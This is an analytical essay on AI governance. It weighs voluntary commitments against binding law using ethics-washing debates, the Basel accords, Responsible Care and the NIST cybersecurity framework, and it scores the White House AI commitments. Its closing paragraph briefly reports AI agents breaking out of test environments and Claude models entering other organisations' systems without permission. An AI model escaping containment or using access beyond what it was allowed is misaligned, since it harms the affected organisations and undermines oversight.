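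Goldmann (2012), in *We Need to Cut Off the Head of the King*, replies that critics like Klabbers overlook soft law's flexibility and the chance to test rules before writing a treaty. Binding international law also has problems of legitimacy. Goldmann's best example is an OECD arrangement on export credits, the loans and guarantees with which governments help their exporters. It sets out detailed conditions and describes itself as a "gentlemen's agreement". Because most states observe these conditions most of the time, the arrangement is hard to dismiss as cover.

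Some uses of soft law fit Klabbers's suspicion better. Shaffer and Pollack's *The Interaction of Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Opinio Juris, 2010) describes states using soft instruments to undermine or reinterpret binding rules, for example in disputes over genetically modified organisms.

In debates about AI, critics usually call this "ethics washing", which means using ethical principles to improve a reputation without limiting any decision. According to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), which applies this literature to OpenAI, companies favour words such as "safety" and "trust" while product plans and release schedules determine what they do. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, criticised the European Commission for threatening stricter rules on AI without specifying when it would impose them. People who wanted binding rules would then have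 to hope for frequent, well-publicised violations.

Critics often cite the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a group of 52 experts wrote for the Commission in 2019. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that 23 of the experts came from companies and only four were specialists in ethics. The words "red lines" and "non-negotiable" were removed from the final version. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger, who helped write the guidelines, called them a compromise he was not proud of, though he still thought they were the best text on the subject in the world. He also accused industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time", a charge Haggstrom (2019) quoted with approval.

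Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns that such criticism can turn into a habit of trivialising ethics altogether. Pasqua traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights back to the guidelines, a result their critics didn't expect. So the standard example of ethics washing is also a source of one of the main binding laws on AI. Metzinger could still be right, since the Act came five years later and companies may have wanted exactly that delay. But the case shows that a text's later effects are weak evidence of what its drafters intended.

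### Experts as a shield from blame

Klabbers's argument is about soft law in general and doesn't explain why experts would help a government avoid enforcement. Political scientists explain this better. Boswell (2008), in *The political functions of expert knowledge*, distinguishes using expertise to make better decisions from two symbolic uses. An organisation can consult experts to look more legitimate, or to lend authority to a position it already holds. Neither use requires the content of the advice to change anything.

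Experts can also take the blame. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, gave participants short descriptions of legislators delegating decisions to agencies and asked how blameworthy each actor was. In one version, the agency had no power to change the outcome, but participants blamed the legislators significantly less than when they brought about the same outcome directly. If voters react like this outside an experiment, a government can protect itself from blame by appointing an expert body that has no power over the outcome.

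Whether legislators delegate to avoid blame is less clear. Lavertu (2015), in *For fear of popular politics?*, compared significant American statutes and found that, by one calculation, those on issues that attracted high public attention had 48% fewer delegating provisions. This suggests that legislators usually keep control when voters are watching, as they would if they cared mostly about policy. Lavertu found signs of blame avoidance only where conflict among legislators was severe.

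The conventional view that legislatures delegate to get expertise also doesn't explain why Congress hasn't invested more in its own capacity, as Stiglitz notes in *Delegating for Trust*. None of this research compares binding with non-binding rules, and a politician can shift blame through a statute just as well as through a non-binding instrument.

### Who writes the missing detail

Ignacio Cofone's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Just Security, June 2026) questions an assumption behind the usual dispute, that experts write the detail, whether or not anyone listens to them. A law may set a general requirement, such as accuracy or human oversight, and leave standards bodies to define it. Cofone argues that when the standards arrive late or not at all, as happened with the EU's AI Act, providers still have to show that they comply, so they define the requirement themselves and document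 how they met it. When a case reaches a court or regulator, that documentation is the only available account of what the law requires, so the companies have set the standard for judging their own systems.

Under Cofone's test, an AI rule is working if a regulator can use it to judge a provider's compliance against something other than the provider's own choices. Suppose a government agency uses AI to screen benefit claims for fraud. If a published standard limits false accusations to 1%, an inspector can compare the system's record with that limit. If the rule requires only "appropriate accuracy", the inspector may have only the threshold that the agency or its supplier chose.

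Detail that sits outside a statute is easier to revise, but someone still has to do it. Title VII, the American statute against employment discrimination, relies on federal guidelines from 1978 to define a fair hiring test. The guidelines were written for paper-and-pencil tests, and neither the agencies nor Congress has produced an equivalent for machine learning. Cofone attributes the problem only partly to law moving more slowly than technology, and also blames underfunded standards bodies, industry participants who prefer loose specifications, and a shortage of people who understand both law and engineering.

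A defender of the companies could answer that they know their systems best and that somebody has to start. Cofone accepts that the companies take a risk, since a court may reject their definitions. But most of his examples are binding laws, so legal force alone does not stop companies from writing a rule's content. His test can therefore show that delegation to experts has failed, but not that anyone wanted it to fail.

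### Five tests

Wagner proposed six criteria for telling serious ethical commitments from superficial ones, including independent oversight, transparent decisions and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. These criteria measure the quality of a commitment, so a sincere but hasty one could fail all six. Separating the design explanation from the cover explanation requires evidence on which their predictions differ. The five tests below were devised for this inquiry from theories of soft law and the disputes just described, and nobody has validated them.

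| Test | Design explanation predicts | Cover explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| What can the expert body do? | It has access, staff and independence, and its findings change outcomes | It has a prominent role but little access or power |
| Where is the text vague? | Only where knowledge is lacking | Also where the answer is known but compliance is costly |
| What prompts revisions? | Technical findings, which sometimes make the rule stricter | Competitive or political pressure, which mostly makes it looser |
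| Why was a binding version rejected? | It would have frozen technical detail | It would have allowed enforcement, even with flexible detail |
| What happens once standards exist? | Authorities make them binding | They stay voluntary, or a new reason for delay appears |

#### What the expert body can do

The body needs access to the models and records it is supposed to judge, and enough staff to use that access. Government spending is useful evidence because a government that leaves a rule non-binding for lack of expertise should be paying to acquire some.

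Standards bodies' independence from governments matters, as does their independence from companies. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy warns that the EU's ways of controlling standards bodies may damage the integrity of European standard-setting. Hennessy reports that the EU admits it interfered in AI standards to an exceptional degree and took part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. Officials may have had good reasons, but their involvement makes the resulting standards partly political decisions.

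The most informative evidence is how a developer responds to an unwelcome finding. If an expert body reported a serious problem and the developer then delayed a release or changed its safeguards, the body has real influence. A record without any such case is ambiguous, because the developer may have been careful or the body may have been unable to object. In Hill's experiment, even a powerless expert body reduced blame, which is a reason not to give much credit for a body's mere presence.

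#### Where the text is vague

Delegation and weak enforcement both predict some vague wording, so the useful cases are those in which people know what to do but would rather not do it. Perhaps nobody knows what score on a biology test should stop a model's release, and an honest drafter might leave the number open. Setting a deadline for reporting a security breach requires no new science, so uncertainty about AI is a poor explanation for a text that says only that companies should report breaches "in a timely manner".

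The missing red lines in the EU guidelines are a similar case. The drafters could have declared certain uses of AI unacceptable without waiting for better measurements. Their failure to do so fits the cover explanation better than the design explanation, but it also fits plain disagreement, since people who can't agree on a ban often settle for language about "tensions". The test therefore works best when surviving drafts show who removed the precise wording and what they said about it at the time.

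#### What prompts revisions

In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford reports that Google dropped the commitment in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Google may have been right to drop it, but no discovery about the safety of AI weapons prompted the change. It therefore isn't the kind of revision that non-binding commitments are meant to allow under the design explanation.

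If evidence prompted a revision, it should be possible to trace the revision to that evidence. For example, researchers might show that a test misses a dangerous ability, and the next edition of the rule might replace the test. Over several revisions, such evidence should sometimes support stricter rules. If every change loosens the rule and comes shortly after a rival's product launch, technical learning is an unlikely explanation.

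Timing can still mislead, because a rival's launch may also reveal technical information, such as a safeguard that works. Unilateral amendments are also hard to classify, because a company that attempts one is neither hiding a breach nor deferring to experts. Its rivals' next actions, and the reasons they give, help to identify this case.

#### Why a binding version was rejected

People who object only to freezing technical detail in law should accept a statute that lets a regulator revise the detail. If they reject that too, they need another reason.

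Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act left the government to define important terms in later regulations. It died in 2025, three years after its introduction. Cofone writes that critics from industry, labour and civil society all complained that they couldn't evaluate a law whose main content had not yet been written. This is some support for the design explanation, because it shows that legislatures can find flexible statutes hard to pass. But the critics wanted more detail in the law, which is a strange reason to prefer a non-binding commitment with even less detail.

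Stated reasons are weak evidence, because any opponent of regulation can respectably say that "the science isn't ready". Lobbying records, rejected amendments and earlier drafts are better evidence. An explicit refusal to make approval mandatory also helps. President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier AI disclaims any authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). That clause rules out compulsory approval no matter how good the tests become, although the same source argues that the order builds much of what a mandatory system would need.

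#### What happens once standards exist

If a rule is voluntary because its standards are unfinished, finishing them should remove the reason for keeping it voluntary. The authorities could then make the current edition of the standards compulsory.

Parts of soft law become binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the AI Act's definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, whose AI principles are non-binding. But adopting a definition costs companies very little. Stronger evidence would be a voluntary limit or outside inspection that became compulsory despite being expensive.

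Legislatures sometimes create duties before experts finish the standards, which weakens any claim that soft law has to come first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that, of the jurisdictions that have passed broad binding laws on AI, all except South Korea have yet to produce the instruments that would put those laws into operation. The drawback, on Cofone's argument, is that companies may fill the gap in the meantime.

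### Explanations that involve neither design nor cover

A text may be non-binding for reasons that have little to do with experts or appearances. The tests need to rule out three such reasons because they are common in AI policy.

The simplest explanation is that the issuer of a non-binding instrument lacked the legal authority to do more. A president generally can't impose new safety duties on private companies without a statute, and a summit of ministers can't legislate for anyone. One test is what the same issuer did where it had authority. If the US government wanted binding rules but couldn't impose them generally, it should at least have written them into its own contracts for AI systems. If it didn't, that would suggest that a lack of authority wasn't the main obstacle.

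Legislative deadlock can also produce voluntary texts. Liu notes that the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025, had not reached a floor vote. Treaties face deadlock too. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) argue that formal international law is stagnating and that informal lawmaking is increasingly replacing it. People who settle for a voluntary text because of deadlock can be expected to keep campaigning for a binding one, as the Obama administration did when it drafted its privacy bill. Deadlock would be a less convincing explanation if the people who wrote the voluntary text had opposed a binding bill.

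Companies may also fear being the first to slow down. Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both delay their models for safety testing, and 6 if neither does. A developer that delays alone earns 3, while its rival earns 12. Each does better by skipping the delay, whatever the other does, so both end up with 6. A law that forced both to delay would give each 10, so a developer whose only fear is slowing down first should welcome it.

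This fear explains why a company won't act alone, but not why several companies together would prefer a promise to a law. A promise without penalties leaves each of them tempted to break it. Foreign competition could explain the preference, because a national law doesn't bind rivals abroad. But a company that gives this reason should support an international rule, or a domestic one that also covers foreign models sold in its market.

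### Mixed motives and ambiguous evidence

The design and cover explanations can both be true of one instrument. An agency's scientists may want a voluntary standard so that they can improve it, while its political leaders want one because it won't embarrass an ally. Companies that sign the same text can also have different motives. One may already do everything the text requires, another may hope to prevent a statute, and a third may sign because refusing would look bad. Where the evidence allows, the tests should therefore apply to particular clauses and signatories rather than to the text as a whole.

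Motives can also change. A company might write a sincere safety policy and begin to use it as cover only when following it becomes expensive. Evidence from the drafting stage and from later revisions would then support different conclusions about the company's motive, each correct for its own period.

Low compliance alone supports neither delegation nor weak enforcement as an explanation. Companies may miss a target because they never meant to meet it, or because the experts haven't finished the test companies need to meet it. Loss avoidance could also produce low compliance, as could a decision to accept a more ambitious target because it was non-binding. High compliance can mislead too, if the text covers only what companies already do.

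Two careful people could also score the same instrument differently. Rost faced this problem in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rates six systems of AI governance, from sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgments and specifies in advance what evidence would count against the paper's conclusions. The voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design of the six, but they covered some of the most capable AI systems. With only six cases, Rost could not tell whether oversight was weak because the technology had advanced beyond what overseers could handle or because the companies had chosen weak oversight.

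## Earlier regimes for banks, chemical plants and cybersecurity

Most AI safety commitments are too recent for anyone to know how they will turn out. Non-binding rules for banks, chemical plants and computer security have longer records. Government supervisors wrote the banking rules, an industry association wrote the chemical code, and a government standards agency wrote the cybersecurity framework.

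### The Basel accords

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders stand to lose. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks find capital expensive, so a country that requires less of it may help its banks compete abroad. But lower requirements also make those banks more likely to fail, and bank failures can spread across borders. Governments therefore have a reason to agree on a minimum.

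The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 27 jurisdictions, sets that minimum. Under its charter (Basel Committee, 2018), its decisions have no legal force. Members decide by consensus and commit to putting each standard into domestic law by an agreed date. The standards are minimums, so members may go beyond them. A member that can't copy a standard word for word should find the closest equivalent.

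The Basel Committee consists of senior officials with authority to commit their institutions, and specialists from the same institutions, not outside advisers, do the technical work. The committee has to consult the public on every draft standard, normally for 90 days, or 45 for a technical amendment. Many of the member institutions then write the domestic regulations and supervise the banks. The US Federal Reserve, for example, sits on the committee and also writes capital rules for American banks. A Basel standard binds banks only through the national rules that copy it.

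#### Adoption on paper and in practice

The committee's 1988 accord required capital of at least 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk:

$$\frac{\text{capital}}{\sum_i w_i A_i} \geq 0.08$$

Here *A* is the amount of each type of asset and *w* is its risk weight. A bank with $100 billion of business loans, weighted at 100%, needs $8 billion of capital.

Ho (2002), in *Compliance with International Soft Law*, examined which of 107 countries implemented the Basel Accord. Market forces explained part of the pattern, which suggests that countries cared about their reputation with foreign investors and banks. Democracies were consistently more likely to implement it. Ho also found some evidence that corruption and divided government made implementation less likely.

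Ho's most surprising result is that countries that had been through a banking crisis were less likely to adopt the accord. This counts against a simple explanation in which experts discover a better rule and the governments that need it adopt it, since these governments should have been the keenest to make banks hold more capital. However, banks that have just lost a lot of money find it hardest to raise capital, so these governments may have seen the point of the rule but thought their banks couldn't meet it.

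A country can adopt the 8% ratio and still have lax rules, because its regulator can define the ratio's terms loosely (Oxford Law Blogs, 2016). In the example above, cutting the risk weight on business loans to 50% would halve the required capital to $4 billion. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the original risk weight but let the bank count $4 billion of weaker instruments as capital. The bank would still report a ratio of 8%, but only half of its reported capital would be shareholders' money.

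Quillin (2004), in *The effects of international soft law on state behaviour*, examined whether the accord brought the rules of 18 developed countries closer together between 1988 and 2000. By the late 1990s, more than 100 countries had implemented the accord, even though it had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had tried systematically to spread it. Quillin describes it as a standard that regulators worldwide "want to be seen to be enforcing". That wish encourages adoption, but it can also encourage loose definitions that leave a bank's real position unchanged.

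#### Members grading members

In 2012 the committee began publishing grades for how well each member's regulations meet the committee's standards. In December 2025 it graded British rules on stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", the second of four grades, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). In 2014 it had given the EU's capital rules the third grade, "materially non-compliant".

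The assessments have identified 98 flaws in national rules, and the authorities have since dealt with most of them, according to *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*. Although some countries have been slow, this is fairly good evidence that checking can change rules even when the checkers can't punish anyone. But the follow-up reports listed by the Basel Committee are self-reported, and fixing the text of a regulation doesn't show that banks are calculating their risks properly. The committee plans to study how consistent banks' calculations are once members have put its latest reforms into effect.

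#### Large members delay

Those reforms are the last part of Basel III, the stricter standards that the committee developed after the 2008 financial crisis. The committee published the reforms between 2017 and 2019, and members agreed to apply them from January 2023, with five years to phase in some elements. By the end of September 2025, the new rules on credit risk were in effect in about 80% of member jurisdictions, and those on market risk, the risk of losses from trading, in fewer than 40%, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025). In March 2026, about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding reforms or would do so shortly, according to the committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026).

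The United States is among the late members. It was the main promoter of the previous accord, Basel II, but had not implemented it before the financial crisis and had still not fully done so when Lyngen (2012) wrote. In 2023 American regulators proposed a version of Basel III that differed significantly from the committee's text and would have raised capital requirements substantially. The proposal failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026).

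The regulators tried again in March 2026 with three proposals, one of which would implement Basel III. Together they would cut the capital needed to meet the main requirement by 4.8% for the largest banks and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). Because the figures cover all three proposals, they don't show that the Basel part alone would loosen the rules. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote by the end of the year.

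The EU has applied the rest of Basel III since January 2025 but has held back the market risk rules. It first postponed them by two years, the longest delay its own regulation allowed. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted temporary changes to the rules that will apply from 2027 to the end of 2029, unless EU governments or the European Parliament object. The changes include a "multiplier" to offset the rules' effect on banks that would otherwise need more capital, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*.

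The European Commission wanted to see what the United States and Britain would do before settling on a long-term approach, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*. A month earlier, Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission would start work on new market risk rules later in the year to keep a level playing field with the United States.

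Fear of moving first explains the delays better than the unilateral amendments that Guzman and Meyer describe, in which a powerful state departs from a soft rule and others follow. European officials said openly that they didn't want their banks to carry a cost that foreign rivals might avoid. The American proposal looks a little like a unilateral amendment, but American regulators present it as a way of completing Basel III, and the committee's standard has not changed.

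A treaty might not have prevented this delay, but it might have made it more embarrassing. Under the theory of loss avoidance, governments that expected to miss deadlines under any legal form had good reason to avoid one that would worsen the consequences. Speed is a less convincing reason for choosing a non-binding form. The committee can amend a technical detail after 45 days of consultation, but one of its largest members has still not adopted the reforms nearly four years after the agreed date.

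### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. Companies had to accept its codes to be members. The codes covered pollution, transport, emergency planning and the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks inside plants. They described management practices and set no limits on emissions. Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had no explicit penalties for poor performance.

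Congress also responded to Bhopal, with a 1986 law that requires large plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the federal government, which publishes the figures. The law covers companies whether or not they belong to the association, so researchers could compare members with non-members without relying on what the members said about themselves.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used these reports to follow about 3,600 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared them with the releases expected from a plant of its size and type. Plants whose owners had joined the programme improved no faster than plants whose owners had not, and some estimates suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions,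 because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without improving their own performance.

Comparing participating companies with others can mislead if companies with worse problems are more likely to join the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating the effect of joining from existing differences. They studied more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. On average, plants owned by participating companies raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of that decline.

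The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that participation prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of more than two-thirds. One possible reason is that a company has more to gain from preventing an explosion than from reducing emissions. An explosion can kill its workers, destroy its equipment and damage the whole industry's reputation, while neighbours may never notice a steady release of chemicals. Both estimates are less certain than they look because they depend on assumptions about why companies joined, but the accident result is evidence that the programme had some effect.

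In the mid-2000s the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, began to require outside auditors to certify its members. This addressed the most common criticism of the programme, that companies were assessing themselves. The three studies can't show whether certification helped, because their data end in 1996 and 2001. The auditors mainly certify management systems. An auditor may confirm that a plant has a procedure for tracking its emissions and reviewing its targets, but the programme still doesn't specify how much the plant may emit.

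### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

In the early 2010s American companies suffered a series of large data breaches and thefts of intellectual property, and no law dealt with the problem quickly or flexibly enough. In 2013 President Obama ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary cybersecurity framework for companies that run critical infrastructure. NIST published it in 2014.

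The framework originally had five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each function, it lists results an organisation should aim for, such as knowing what equipment is on its network, and refers to more detailed technical standards. Organisations decide which results matter and how far to pursue them, and there is no pass mark. Later in 2014, Congress gave NIST a continuing role in developing the framework but kept it explicitly voluntary.

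Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the framework became compulsory for federal agencies. An existing law made a chief information officer at each agency responsible for security and required the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, to audit the security programme every year. In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security reorganised the audit questions around the five functions. This required no new law or order, but from then on auditors assessed agencies using the framework's categories.

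The requirement came a year later, in a 2017 executive order by President Trump. The order and a memo from the budget office gave agencies 90 days to report on their cybersecurity risks and explain how they were implementing the framework. Agency heads were personally accountable, and the budget office could flag or cut the technology budget of an agency that did badly. Because the staff and audits already existed, agencies could comply without creating new posts.

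The framework then spread through government contracts, according to Liu, and many private companies adopted it as their usual approach. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states wrote it into "safe harbour" laws. If hackers steal customer records and the customers sue, a company in one of these states can defend itself by showing that its security programme followed a recognised standard such as the framework. The framework is still voluntary, but a company that follows no recognised standard gives up this defence.

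This is a success for a voluntary text, but a limited one. The 2017 requirement covers only the executive branch, and a later president could cancel it unilaterally. The framework remains voluntary for most private infrastructure, the group NIST originally wrote it for. The safe-harbour laws also leave courts with the problem Cofone describes, because a framework without a pass mark gives them little besides a company's own records to judge its choices against. Liu measures success by how many organisations adopted the framework, which doesn't show whether they suffered fewer breaches.

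### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

The Obama administration had tried something similar for privacy two years before NIST published its framework. The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code, described seven rights people should have over their personal data. Companies, privacy groups and others were to negotiate detailed codes based on these rights, a process critics called toothless. A draft bill based on the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights found no sponsor in Congress, and critics objected that it would have overridden stronger state laws.

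Liu attributes the different outcomes to the White House having leverage over federal agencies and contractors but not over companies such as Facebook. A privacy code for the whole economy therefore needed action by Congress, where privacy was divisive.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Congress never required private companies in general to follow the cybersecurity framework either. Judged by what they made private companies do, the two texts differ mainly in that state legislatures and government contractors adopted only one of them. They also differ in cost, for reasons unrelated to the government's powers. Better security protects a company's own property, whereas giving customers control over their data may reduce the company's advertising revenue. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more.

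The ideas in the privacy code reappeared in state law. California passed a privacy law in 2018 that gave consumers rights to see and delete data about them, and other states followed. But these laws came from state politics, and the federal code's voluntary phase did little to prepare for them. No expert agency had used the intervening years to develop detailed standards that the states could adopt, as NIST had for cybersecurity.

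### Applying the tests

The table applies the five tests to the regimes that lasted. It leaves out the privacy code because that code never developed far enough to have standards, checks or revisions.

| Test | Basel accords | Responsible Care | Cybersecurity Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the expert body do? | Members grade each other's rules and supervise their own banks | The association wrote the codes; outside auditors came much later | NIST writes the text; inspectors general audit federal agencies |
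| Where is the text vague? | The ratios are precise, but countries can apply the definitions loosely | It describes management practices without emission limits | It lists results without a pass mark |
| What prompts revisions? | A crisis made the standards stricter; competition delayed adoption | Criticism of self-assessment led to outside audits | NIST revises it after public consultation |
| Why was a binding version rejected? | Supervisors generally cannot conclude treaties for their countries | Binding safety rules arrived anyway, alongside the codes | Congress chose to keep it voluntary in 2014 |
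| What happens once standards exist? | Countries turn them into law, often late | They remain a condition of association membership | They bind federal agencies and offer a legal defence in some states |

The cybersecurity case fits poorly with the design explanation, which holds that legal force would stop experts from updating the detail. The 2017 order required agencies to use the framework "or any successor document", so a new edition applies to them without a new order. Ohio's safe-harbour law gives companies a year to adjust when NIST revises the text. The president and Ohio's legislators both gave the framework legal consequences while leaving NIST free to change it. Fear of freezing the detail is therefore a poor reason to keep a standard voluntary once a competent body exists to maintain it.

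Banking supports the design explanation better, though only in part. The committee has expertise, its members have real power over banks, and it made its standards stricter after the financial crisis showed that the old ones were too weak. But the design explanation doesn't predict how the large members behaved afterwards. When the EU held back the market risk rules, the Commission gave competition as the reason, not a discovery about how to measure trading losses. It is also hard to call this cover, since the Commission stated its reason and published the dates.

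Responsible Care comes closest to fitting the cover explanation, at least on pollution. Plants already had to measure their toxic releases, so the association could have set a target without any new science. The subject wasn't too technical for regulators, since the federal workplace safety agency issued binding rules on preventing major chemical accidents in 1992. But the codes reduced accidents, which they should not have done if they were only for show. The association may have been sincere about reducing risks to its members and less interested in risks to other people. That would be a reason to examine the parts of an AI company's safety policy that protect the company separately from those that protect only outsiders.

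These regimes may be a poor guide to AI because banks, chemical plants and federal agencies already faced supervisors. Bank examiners can inspect a bank's books and restrict its business. Environmental and workplace inspectors could visit a chemical plant whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care, and federal agencies had inspectors general long before NIST wrote its framework. In each case, someone with legal authority could adopt the voluntary standard or deal with the worst conduct it failed to prevent. The United States has no equivalent supervisor with routine access to AI developers' models and records.

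The objection is right about banking and cybersecurity, the two regimes whose standards later gained legal force. In both, people who already had power over the regulated organisations took up a non-binding text. An AI standard of the same quality might have nobody to take it up. Supervision was not enough in the chemical industry, however, where government inspectors existed throughout the years when members' pollution compared badly with that of other companies. That failure became visible because the law forced every plant to publish its releases. Frontier developers publish test results, but they largely choose the tests, and there is no agreed measure of danger comparable to kilograms of a toxic chemical.

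Government purchasing could partly replace a supervisor. Liu argues that the federal government buys enough AI to repeat what it did in cybersecurity, and that it could do so with the voluntary model reviews President Trump ordered in June 2026. AI companies want federal contracts for the money and because other customers follow the government's choices. But a buyer's power depends on how much the seller wants the sale, so it would be weakest over a developer that earns nearly all its revenue elsewhere or one that releases a model's weights for anyone to download.

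## Company promises to the White House

Presidents Joe Biden, in July 2023, and Donald Trump, in September 2026, each asked AI companies to sign a list of safety measures. Neither president had a general AI law to enforce, and neither list came with a penalty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have signed both.

### The eight commitments of 2023

Biden's officials worked out the terms in consultation with technology leaders, according to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had promised to:

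1. have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, including theft by employees;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them;
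6. publish the abilities, limits and proper uses of each major new model;
7. do research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

Officials presented the commitments as temporary. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a bridge to government action. Congress has not passed such a law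 since, so by their own terms the commitments should still apply.

The commitments delegated a small part of their content to others. Each company promised to join a forum that could develop shared standards and to use independent experts in its red-teaming. But no forum had authority to decide how much testing was enough, and each company picked its own experts.

The commitments gave nobody the job of checking whether the companies kept them. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) likewise found no terms on enforcement or compliance, but warned that the FTC might use the ban on deceptive practices against a company that broke its public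 promise.

### Scoring the promises

The White House had not arranged a check on whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later attempted one in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 signatories on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team used only material that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

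The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13%. Scores also varied greatly between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on social risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
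| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. Its introduction gives an average of 17% and lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but its table gives Palantir a full score, which raises the average to 23%. The top score, for marking AI-generated content, is high partly because companies that made no audio or image models had nothing to mark and many of them received a pass. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

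A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its weights well without saying how, since the details could help someone steal them. The low scores on weight security are therefore weak evidence of bad conduct. The eight companies that scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws are harder to excuse, because people need to know about a reward scheme before they can respond to it.

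A passing score can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against it. Meta, for example, received a passing score for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The promise was to work on "protecting children", so the researchers had to decide what would satisfy it.

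The larger difficulty is that the study can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues scored the companies at only one date and, unlike the researchers who studied Responsible Care, had no outsiders to compare them with. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they also do that to advertise them. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better.

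The 53% average therefore fits the design and cover explanations about equally well. Companies may have fallen short because experts had not yet worked out what good red-teaming involves, or because the companies never meant to do much.

The lack of any reporting system is more informative than the scores. Officials learn little from a trial period before legislation if nobody has to record the results. A year after the companies made their commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had to write to the seven original signatories to ask what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company report on every commitment six months after making it. Such reports would have cost very little and needed no new science.

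### The accord of September 2026

Trump's accord followed several months of incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Meta had disclosed a testing incident, and Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Midterm elections were five weeks away, and more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI, according to a poll reported in Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

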